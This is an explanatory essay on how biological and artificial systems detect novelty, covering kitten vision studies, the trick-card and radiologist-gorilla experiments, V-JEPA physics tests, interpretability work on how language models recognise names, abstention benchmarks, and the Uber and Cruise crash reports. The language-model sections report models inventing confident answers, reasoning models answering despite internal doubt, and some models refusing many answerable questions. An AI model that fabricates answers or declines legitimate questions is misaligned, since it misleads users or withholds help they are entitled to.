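A fly's receptors are fixed at birth, but experience can change what an animal's brain encodes. In an experiment published in 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised two kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day inside a cylinder painted with black and white stripes. One kitten saw only vertical stripes and the other only horizontal ones. *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning* (Blakemore and Mitchell, 1973) reports that after almost 300 hours of this, neither kitten had any neurons in the visual cortex that responded to the orientation perpendicular to its stripes. No part of the cortex was unresponsive, so the neurons seemed to have changed which orientations they responded to instead of dying off.

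The kittens behaved accordingly. When an experimenter waved a stick held vertically, one kitten followed it and played with it while the other looked about vacantly. When the experimenter turned the stick on its side, the kittens swapped roles. Taken at face value, this result illustrates the encoding claim, because the kitten that ignored the stick hardly registered it and so did not find it strange.

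*Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) reviews later experiments that make the effect look weaker. Some early studies also found no neurons for the missing orientation, but others found no effect on the range of orientations, and one found a modest shift. Later imaging of larger areas of cortex showed that the experienced orientation took up about 60% more space than usual in one study and three to six times as much in others. Some researchers used striped cylinders while others fitted the kittens with goggles, and some early studies may have sampled neurons unevenly.

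The effect also depends on age. In *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009) found that two weeks of goggles enlarged the area of cortex responding to the experienced orientation if the cats started wearing them 16 to 30 days after birth. If they started after day 50, that area ended up smaller than usual.

There is much less evidence about what such animals can see. Mitchell (2025), in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods*, recalls that the early tests of stripe-reared cats took so long that the cats were young adults by the end and might have partly recovered. He also describes people whose astigmatism, which blurs lines at certain angles, went uncorrected in childhood. As adults, even with the right glasses, they saw fine stripes less sharply at some of those angles.

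The safest conclusion is that narrow experience weakens the encoding of what that experience lacked, but may not erase it. Similarly, Yang, Kar and colleagues found that training image classifiers on one domain weakened their information about the domain without removing it. The comparison is loose, though, because kittens have some orientation-selective neurons before they open their eyes, while an untrained network starts with random weights.

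### Trick playing cards

The kittens may have lacked the features they needed. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, studied people who could easily see the relevant features and still missed what was odd. They showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, one at a time. Between one and four of the cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer each time, up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row.

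The students needed 28 milliseconds on average for normal cards and 114 for trick cards. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but about 10% of the trick cards defeated them even at one second. Recognition became much faster once a student knew that such cards existed:

| What the student had already recognised | Time needed for a trick card |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 ms |
| Only normal cards | 420 ms |
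| One trick card | 230 ms |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 ms |

These times are too long to fit an overall average of 114 milliseconds, so Bruner and Postman may have used different kinds of average, and the trend is clearer than the exact numbers.

All but one of the students reported a trick card as a normal one at least once, often with confidence. One called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row. Others saw a compromise, such as a purple six of spades. A similar error might occur with the electric unicycle, because its rider fits the category "pedestrian" so well that the wheel has little effect on the classification.

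Some students had a "sense of wrongness" before they could say what was wrong. Six noticed that the symbols seemed upside down, which they would have been if the card were the suit the students thought it was, and four of them went on to identify the card. They noticed a problem before they understood it, which is evidence against the comprehension claim, but they could do so only because they knew playing cards very well.

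Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, used the experiment in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), writing that it "deserves to be far better known outside the trade" (reprinted in Robson 2025, *Words Worth Noting*). Kuhn argued that scientists, like the students, tend at first to see what they expect, and that they can notice an anomaly only if they have a precise expectation for it to violate. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays after noticing a screen glowing when he knew enough about his apparatus to expect it to stay dark. Someone without that knowledge would not have found the glow surprising.

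Kuhn's claim requires more of an observer than the encoding claim does. A person who has never played cards can see that a spade is red, so they have the information, but it isn't an anomaly to them. The observer must know what is normal, but doesn't need to understand the anomaly or know how to deal with it. Röntgen needed no theory of X-rays to notice the glow. This suggests that an engineered detector with a detailed model of ordinary traffic could detect many anomalies without a model of every possible vehicle.

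The experiment supports Kuhn less strongly than its fame suggests. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings do not fit the idea that people resist incongruities. Flashing a card for a tenth of a second also differs from how people normally see things. A car's camera normally gets many frames of the same rider, though more frames may not help if they all go through the same encoder and are scored the same way.

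### Radiologists and the gorilla

An expert with precise expectations can still miss an anomaly, even with plenty of time. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, in five CT scans. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that 20 of the 24 did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

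Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, reports that researchers have also tested medically relevant surprises, such as a large breast mass. The radiologists in the gorilla study surely knew that lungs do not contain gorillas, and would have known how to respond if they noticed one. They had all the understanding that the comprehension claim could require, and most of them still missed the gorilla. Understanding is therefore not sufficient for detecting novelty, whether or not it is necessary.

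It is less clear whether expertise helped at all. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) points out that none of the novices who did the same task noticed the gorilla. The four radiologists who noticed it may therefore have benefited from their training. The same paper argues that expertise can also make people miss more.

The radiologists were looking for small bright spots, and the gorilla was dark. Similarly, the detectors that Anthony and colleagues tested did worse on marks that did not look like the lesions the network had learned to classify. In both cases, the task seems to affect which differences are detected, but the causes differ. People have limited attention, so searching for nodules uses up capacity that might have gone to noticing the gorilla. A computer can run a second, unrelated check on every image without doing the first one any worse, so engineers can add one as a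 remedy.

### Testing video models like infants

Infants can't say when something seems wrong, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches two scenes that are alike except for one impossible event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side in one scene, but never reappears in the other. If infants look longer at the second scene, researchers infer that the infants expected the ball to go on existing. Since infants might just find one display prettier, experimenters usually show them similar scenes first until they lose interest.

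This kind of surprise differs from the fly's. *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) describes the simplest form of novelty detection as searching a memory for a match to the new observation. The ball, the screen and the empty floor may all be familiar to the infant, so the anomaly lies in the order of events. To detect it, the infant has to predict what comes next.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave the same kind of test to V-JEPA, a network that Meta trained on unlabelled videos. During training, the software hides part of each video. An encoder *e* computes a representation of the visible part, and a second network *p* uses it to predict the representation of the hidden part. Training reduces the error

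‖*p*(*e*(visible)) − *e*′(hidden)‖₁,

which adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Here *e*′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Some such safeguard is necessary, because an encoder that gave every video the same representation would make the prediction perfect. It would also produce no surprise at anything, which is feature collapse in its most extreme form.

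Garrido and colleagues gave the network the first frames of a video and had it predict the representation of the frames that followed. They used the prediction error as the surprise score. In each pair of videos, they counted the one with the higher score as the network's choice of the impossible video, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did barely better than networks with random weights. The language models were shown both videos and asked which was impossible. Both are old by now, and answering a question is a different task from producing a prediction error, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

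The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is more useful, although its training data and exact task also differed from V-JEPA's. An error measured in pixels includes much unpredictable texture and lighting, which may hide the effect of a missing ball. Predicting in a learned representation removes much of that noise, but only because the encoder discards whatever is hard to predict. The method therefore relies on the kind of information loss that people worry about in encoders.

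A smaller version of V-JEPA was good at some kinds of violation and poor at others:

| Impossible event involves | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support (objects resting on nothing) | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Continuity of motion | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects ceasing to exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Change of shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
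| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

It was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting changes of colour, collisions, or objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the frame rate is too low for collisions and that such interactions are rare in the training videos. They offer no such explanation for colour. An encoder that discarded colour as unimportant would give this result, as the encoding claim predicts, but they did not test whether this encoder had done so.

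The choice of videos mattered more than their number. Trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, the network still scored above 70% on every property tested. Trained on short clips of hand movements, it scored almost at chance.

V-JEPA gives the comprehension claim some of its best support. The network detects an impossible event only by predicting what should have happened, and a machine would need much the same ability to plan its actions. But handling an event takes more than this ability. V-JEPA predicts from clips of three or four seconds without taking part in the events, and it cannot take account of what anyone decides to do. Its knowledge is also quite general, since knowing that objects persist applies to any object that vanishes, including kinds it has never encountered.

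The high score on IntPhys does not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more varied simulated scenes to test whether a viewer expects objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and remain solid. Most of the models tested performed at chance, while people were almost perfect. Garrido and colleagues had suggested that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact, and the title of a later paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), is consistent with that suggestion.

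These tests are also easier than driving in that the software only has to rank two nearly identical videos, one of which is certainly impossible. A car has one stream of video, so it needs a threshold for prediction error. Ordinary streets are full of things nobody can predict, such as a pigeon taking off or a car door opening, all of which produce prediction errors.

An electric unicycle breaks no law of physics, so knowing that objects persist won't help the car detect it, though its speed might. If the car's software classifies the rider as a pedestrian, it will predict that he moves about 0.7 metres in the next half second. At 50 km/h he will cover nearly 7 metres, and the prediction error could raise an alarm even if no engineer had thought of measuring speed. But the error appears only once he is moving. While he waits at the kerb with one foot on the ground, the prediction for a pedestrian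 is correct, so it gives no warning of how fast he will set off.

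## Tests on language models

The fruit fly's circuit recognises an odour without any information about its source, and large language models seem to do something similar with names. A chatbot may decline to answer a question about an unfamiliar athlete. If it can do so without any of the facts needed for an answer, noticing this kind of gap in knowledge is easier than filling it, which counts against the comprehension claim. But chatbots also hallucinate, or invent answers, and researchers have traced some of these inventions to the same mechanism that lets a model decline.

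### Declining by default

Anthropic studied this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its small, older models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, breaks the network's activity into features that respond to recognisable things, such as a sport or a particular person, and maps which features strengthen or weaken which others.

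The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised that it could find no record of him. When they asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The map suggests the following steps:

1. Any question put to the chatbot activates "can't answer" features, which push it towards an apology.
2. Any name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
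3. A name the model has learned a lot about also activates features specific to that person. These activate "known answer" features, which suppress the features in the first two steps.
4. With nothing pushing the model to decline, features for basketball determine the answer.

Batkin's name never triggers the third step, so the model declines. The absence of any response specific to him is enough, so the model doesn't need a feature that marks him as obscure. Dietterich's familiarity hypothesis describes image classifiers in much the same way.

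To test the map, the researchers changed the features' activity directly. When they boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". However, boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The changes that worked were also large compared with the features' normal activity, so the map is probably incomplete.

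### A familiar name with an unfamiliar question

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let the language model's default tendency to decline to answer be 1, and let *k* be the strength of the "known answer" features. The model declines when 1 − *k* is positive. Suppose *k* is 0 for Batson, 1.5 for Karpathy and 3 for Jordan. Karpathy's name stops the model from declining, whether or not it has stored the titles of his papers. Other features then supply a plausible guess, such as a famous deep-learning paper for a deep-learning researcher.

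Anthropic's researchers found that several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

The encoding claim predicts this failure. If *k* depends only on the name, it has the same value for a question about Karpathy's profession, which the model can answer, and one about his papers, which it can't, so no threshold on *k* can separate the two questions. The real features may also depend partly on the question, but evidently not enough to prevent this mistake.

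Fame alone doesn't explain such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two candidate scientists, and errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. A Claude model on a low setting erred in 17% of those cases and 34% of the others. The paper concludes that a learned link between a person and an attribute, such as a field or an award, can override the details of the question. Karpathy's link to deep learning may have mattered as much as how familiar his name was.

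### Switching recognition on and off

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers left out entities in between.

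They gave each feature a separation score,

*s* = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it),

and reversed the sign when looking for features of unknown entities. To find general features, they picked those whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. The best "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma responded to "Michael Joordan", to a film called "20 Angry Men" and to a song called "Turquoise Submarine".

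These features also responded to real novelty. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often.

The researchers then switched the features on artificially by replacing a representation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where *d* is the direction of the feature and α sets the strength. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma decline almost every question about unknown entities, and even a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing its direction from the network's weights made the model decline much less often. The model normally declined to discuss Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented facts about him when the researchers boosted the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

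Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base version of Gemma, which had been trained only to predict text. Later chatbot training apparently linked an existing familiarity signal to declining to answer. So a broad training task can preserve information useful for detecting novelty without being designed to, which is consistent with the second step of the argument but not guaranteed by it.

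The signal for whether an answer would be right was weaker. Among questions that a Gemma chatbot answered, the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. A model can easily get a fact wrong about a familiar entity. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model, when working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

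Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and knowledge separately in four Polish language models. The test used names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each type. Brzezinka measured how concentrated each model's internal activity was in a few neurons before the model began to answer.

This simple score separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model. It did about as well at separating famous names from obscure real ones, so it wasn't just detecting made-up words. The ability to describe the 42 famous athletes correctly in five out of five attempts depended much more on size:

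| Model size (parameters) | Athletes described correctly, strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict grading understates what the smallest model knew, partly because it penalised answers cut short by a length limit. But even under lenient grading, the model could reliably describe only six of the athletes, while its activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. This is strong evidence against the comprehension claim, at least for names.

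The models made almost no use of the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. The signal was also a poor predictor of whether an answer about a famous athlete would be correct. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed predicted this better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Dickson (2026) reports in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* that researchers at Google and the Technion found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested but could not recall about a third without extra reasoning. To decline at the right times, a model therefore has to predict whether its recall will succeed, and the familiarity of a name isn't enough to predict that.

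Newer models still make mistakes about names. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise only 5%, but it treated 66% of slightly altered famous names as the famous person. This is often helpful, because the user has probably misspelled the name. But if the name belongs to someone else, the model makes the same kind of error as a car that classifies a unicyclist as a pedestrian.

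### Questions that have no good answer

A question can also be unanswerable even though every word in it is familiar. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good answer would ask for the weight or point out that it is missing.

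Their benchmark has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out necessary information, or don't make clear what the user wants. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question. They also included answerable questions and measured how often a model abstained when it should, counting a caveat or a request for more information as abstaining.

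The 20 models tested are old now. Results ranged from almost zero on a set of medical questions to nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer. Llama 3.1 had almost the same average with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Across two reasoning models, abstention was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy on answerable questions. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to think raised its accuracy further, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

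The comprehension claim should be strongest here, because noticing that the dog's weight is missing requires knowing that the dose depends on it. But the reasoning models were better at solving complete problems and worse at declining to answer incomplete ones, so lack of understanding can't be the whole explanation. Their written reasoning often contained doubts, but they gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

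Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training is to blame. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, so the model learns to guess. Telling models when to abstain improved results for both ordinary and reasoning models, which also suggests that part of the problem is how models use the information they have.

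The wording of a question also matters. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 things that don't exist, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". These inventions are the verbal counterpart of semantic anomalies on the road. Six fairly small models wrongly accepted 16.2% of them when asked whether the thing existed, but 33.4% when asked what it meant. So in many cases the models could reject an invention but didn't when the question assumed it existed. Larger models and reasoning models were often no better.

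*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that a model needs different signals to avoid wrong answers and to avoid questions that nobody should try to answer. Uncertainty about the answer isn't a reliable sign of a bad question, just as an image classifier's uncertainty about labels isn't a reliable sign of a novel object.

### Do stronger models abstain better?

Models have improved greatly since those tests, but fewer wrong answers could mean either that they abstain better or that they know more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to tell which. It is a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions, such as what the heating value of coal coke is to one decimal place. Most models will recognise coal coke, so the benchmark largely tests unfamiliar questions about familiar subjects. Models are told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

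The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions),

which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In October 2026, the company behind the benchmark released a harder version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table includes some figures calculated from the published scores:

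| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, mainly because it knew more. When it didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about 69% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon knew less than Fable 5.1 but was far better at abstaining, and another Gemini 4 model, Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%. The two versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable, since the newer one leaves out questions that had become too easy, but the contrast between Fable and Carbon doesn't depend on comparing the versions.

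Stronger models therefore know more, but they don't necessarily abstain better. Jackson and colleagues also found that general intelligence did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. Gemini 4 is capable and has a low rate, so the difference probably lies in how developers train their models. Developers' own figures call for some caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day.

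A model can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining too many questions. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with only a billion parameters. *Know2Guess* (2026) measured both useful abstention and needless refusal. Qwen3-8B had a perfect score for useful abstention but declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.92 for useful abstention and declined only 6% of the questions it should have answered, so models of about the same size can become more selective about what they decline.

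One way to train this selectivity is to reward abstaining directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that receives a stated reward *c* for answering "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *c*. A user could ask for more caution by raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.8. But the model still has to estimate its chance of being right, and if it overestimates because a name is familiar, a higher *c* may not stop it from inventing an answer.

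## The record of driverless cars in service

After a crash, investigators can often recover what a car's software computed from one tenth of a second to the next, which is more detail than most benchmarks provide about a detector. But they investigate only when something has gone wrong, so a crash report can show how detection failed once but not how often it works. Uber's test cars had driven one road in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there, and the crash doesn't show how many unusual things the cars had passed safely.

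A report can still help distinguish three kinds of failure: the software had no sign that anything was unusual, it had a sign but did not use it, or it misclassified a novel event as a familiar one.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

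The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted each object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its category. For instance, it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, as if a new object had appeared.

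| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
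| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the road throughout, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. Comparing two of her positions a moment apart would have shown that she was moving sideways. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, and when it kept a label, it assumed that she would follow the lane.

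The car had time to stop, even though Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Those limits imply a stopping distance of about 41 metres from 44 mph, which the car would cover in roughly two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction within three seconds of detection would therefore have been early enough.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and it relied on the operator to take over in a real emergency. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. By the end of the delay, braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent the collision, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the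 woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

The software had signs of novelty but used them badly. One was the label "other", which made the system less cautious instead of more. Another was that the label kept changing. Agia's robot monitor flags constantly changing plans as a sign of trouble. A similar check on labels might have raised an alarm seconds earlier, without needing any concept of a person pushing a bicycle.

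Uber knew the situation could arise. Its operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and the company trained them for it. But the software had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to brake without the delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which the company ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of the software. That version classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next surprise, because the engineers already knew about this one. It also doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new software both kept her past positions and labelled her correctly.

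### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman who had stopped partway across a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the taxi's data in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published with some passages blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) recommends assuming that the report presents the company as favourably as possible.

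The taxi's software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predictions were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked the predicted paths only for conflicts with the taxi's path, so it did not use this information.

After the Nissan hit her, the software kept losing track of her. It finally braked because it detected something in the space ahead, though it couldn't classify it. The braking command came a quarter of a second before impact and slowed the taxi only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that a command 0.78 seconds before impact, when the woman landed in the taxi's lane, would have avoided contact. It also concluded that a human driver would probably not have reacted in time.

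The software then made a worse error when it concluded that the impact was at the side. To choose a response, it had to estimate whether the impact was at the front, the rear or a side, using the tracked object's position just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the taxi that its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could detect only one raised leg.

A side impact triggered a manoeuvre to get out of traffic by stopping in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software treat the position as unacceptable. The taxi paused for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged the woman about 20 feet.

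Here Cruise's software mistook a novel event for a familiar one. It seems to have had no way to record that the position of the impact was unclear, and the harm came from the definite position it settled on. Its failure to identify what the taxi had hit did no harm at this stage, because it responded to a collision with any unclassified object as if the taxi had hit a person.

The taxi stopped because of a much cruder signal, a mismatch in its wheel speeds. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel spun. About six seconds after impact, software that monitors the car for malfunctions put it into a restricted mode, and it came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The wheel check used no information about people or collisions, so the comprehension claim does not hold for this kind of detection. But the check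 worked only after she had been dragged, and such lateness is the usual weakness of monitors of a machine's own behaviour. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

### Avoiding obstacles that have no name

Engineers reasonably reply to the worry about unrecognisable vehicles that a car can avoid an object without identifying it. Using lidar, software can divide the space around the car into small cells, marking them as occupied where laser pulses bounce back and free where the pulses pass through. The car then plans a path through the free cells. A sofa, a carnival float and an electric unicycle all occupy cells, whether or not anyone has trained a network to recognise them.

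A car can also measure an object's motion without labelling it. Suppose an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's path in one scan and 5 metres to the left half a second later. Whatever the object is, it is approaching the path at 2 metres per second and will reach it in another 2.5 seconds if it keeps going. A car that worked this way could measure an electric unicyclist's speed directly, provided that the label "pedestrian" did not override the measurement. In Tempe, a label overrode the sensors' measurements.

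This kind of detection still depends on what the system encodes, as the encoding claim implies. Designers have decided in advance that occupied space matters, much as an engineer might decide to measure the height and speed of upright figures. Occupied space is an unusually good choice because nearly every object that could injure someone takes up space, including objects nobody has invented yet. A car can therefore avoid many collisions with solid objects without much understanding.

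False stops are one drawback. Steam from a manhole, spray from a lorry or a drifting plastic bag can also reflect laser pulses, and a car that brakes hard for each of them may cause a crash behind it. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent false stops, but at 43 mph a car travels 19 metres in that second. Uber later removed the delay and told investigators that false alarms had not increased. By then it had restarted testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and was driving at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

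The cars also have blind spots. The Cruise taxi lost track of the woman when she was close to its body. Laser pulses mostly pass through clean glass, so a car might detect a person carrying a large pane across the road but miss most of the pane. It may not recognize a hole in the road or a patch of wet concrete as an obstacle, because neither sticks up.

### Stopping and asking for help

The second part of the engineering reply is that remote staff can supply the judgement the car lacks. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, and one of them could see that the woman had been thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. But the taxi had started moving again 1.8 seconds after the impact. By the time a three-second video reached the staff, the taxi had already mislabelled the collision and begun to pull over (Fortune, 2024).

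People who understood the situation were therefore only a few seconds away. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed their approval before moving, and that a short wait after any collision is worth the disruption to traffic. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company said the cars tended to pull over after some collisions when they should have stayed in place.

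Remote help, like the mentor in Plaut's theorems, is useful only if the system requests it at the right time. Nothing prompts a car to wait for advice once it has classified its situation as an ordinary side impact. Remote staff are also too slow to help in the moments before a crash, and nobody in Arizona could have braked for the woman in 0.78 seconds.

Cruise's taxis had repeatedly blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have encouraged a design that moved cars quickly out of the way. Such manoeuvres aim for what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop, which may not be the least risky thing to do.

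Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, ran into the opposite difficulty in December 2025. A power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Stopping kept them from driving blindly through junctions, but they blocked other traffic. A dark traffic light is easy to detect, and the simple rule for human drivers is to treat the junction as an all-way stop. Detecting the problem did not give the cars a safe way to get through the junction or out of the way.

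Events such as power cuts are also hard for remote assistance to handle, because they put many cars in the same unfamiliar situation at once, whereas a strange object on one street affects only a few. A team large enough for scattered requests may not be able to answer so many together.

### A closed road with nothing in the way

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. It called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated entries into work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police officers who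 were holding back the traffic behind them.

Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It still paused freeway driving everywhere, including the three areas outside California where it had offered freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the California restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

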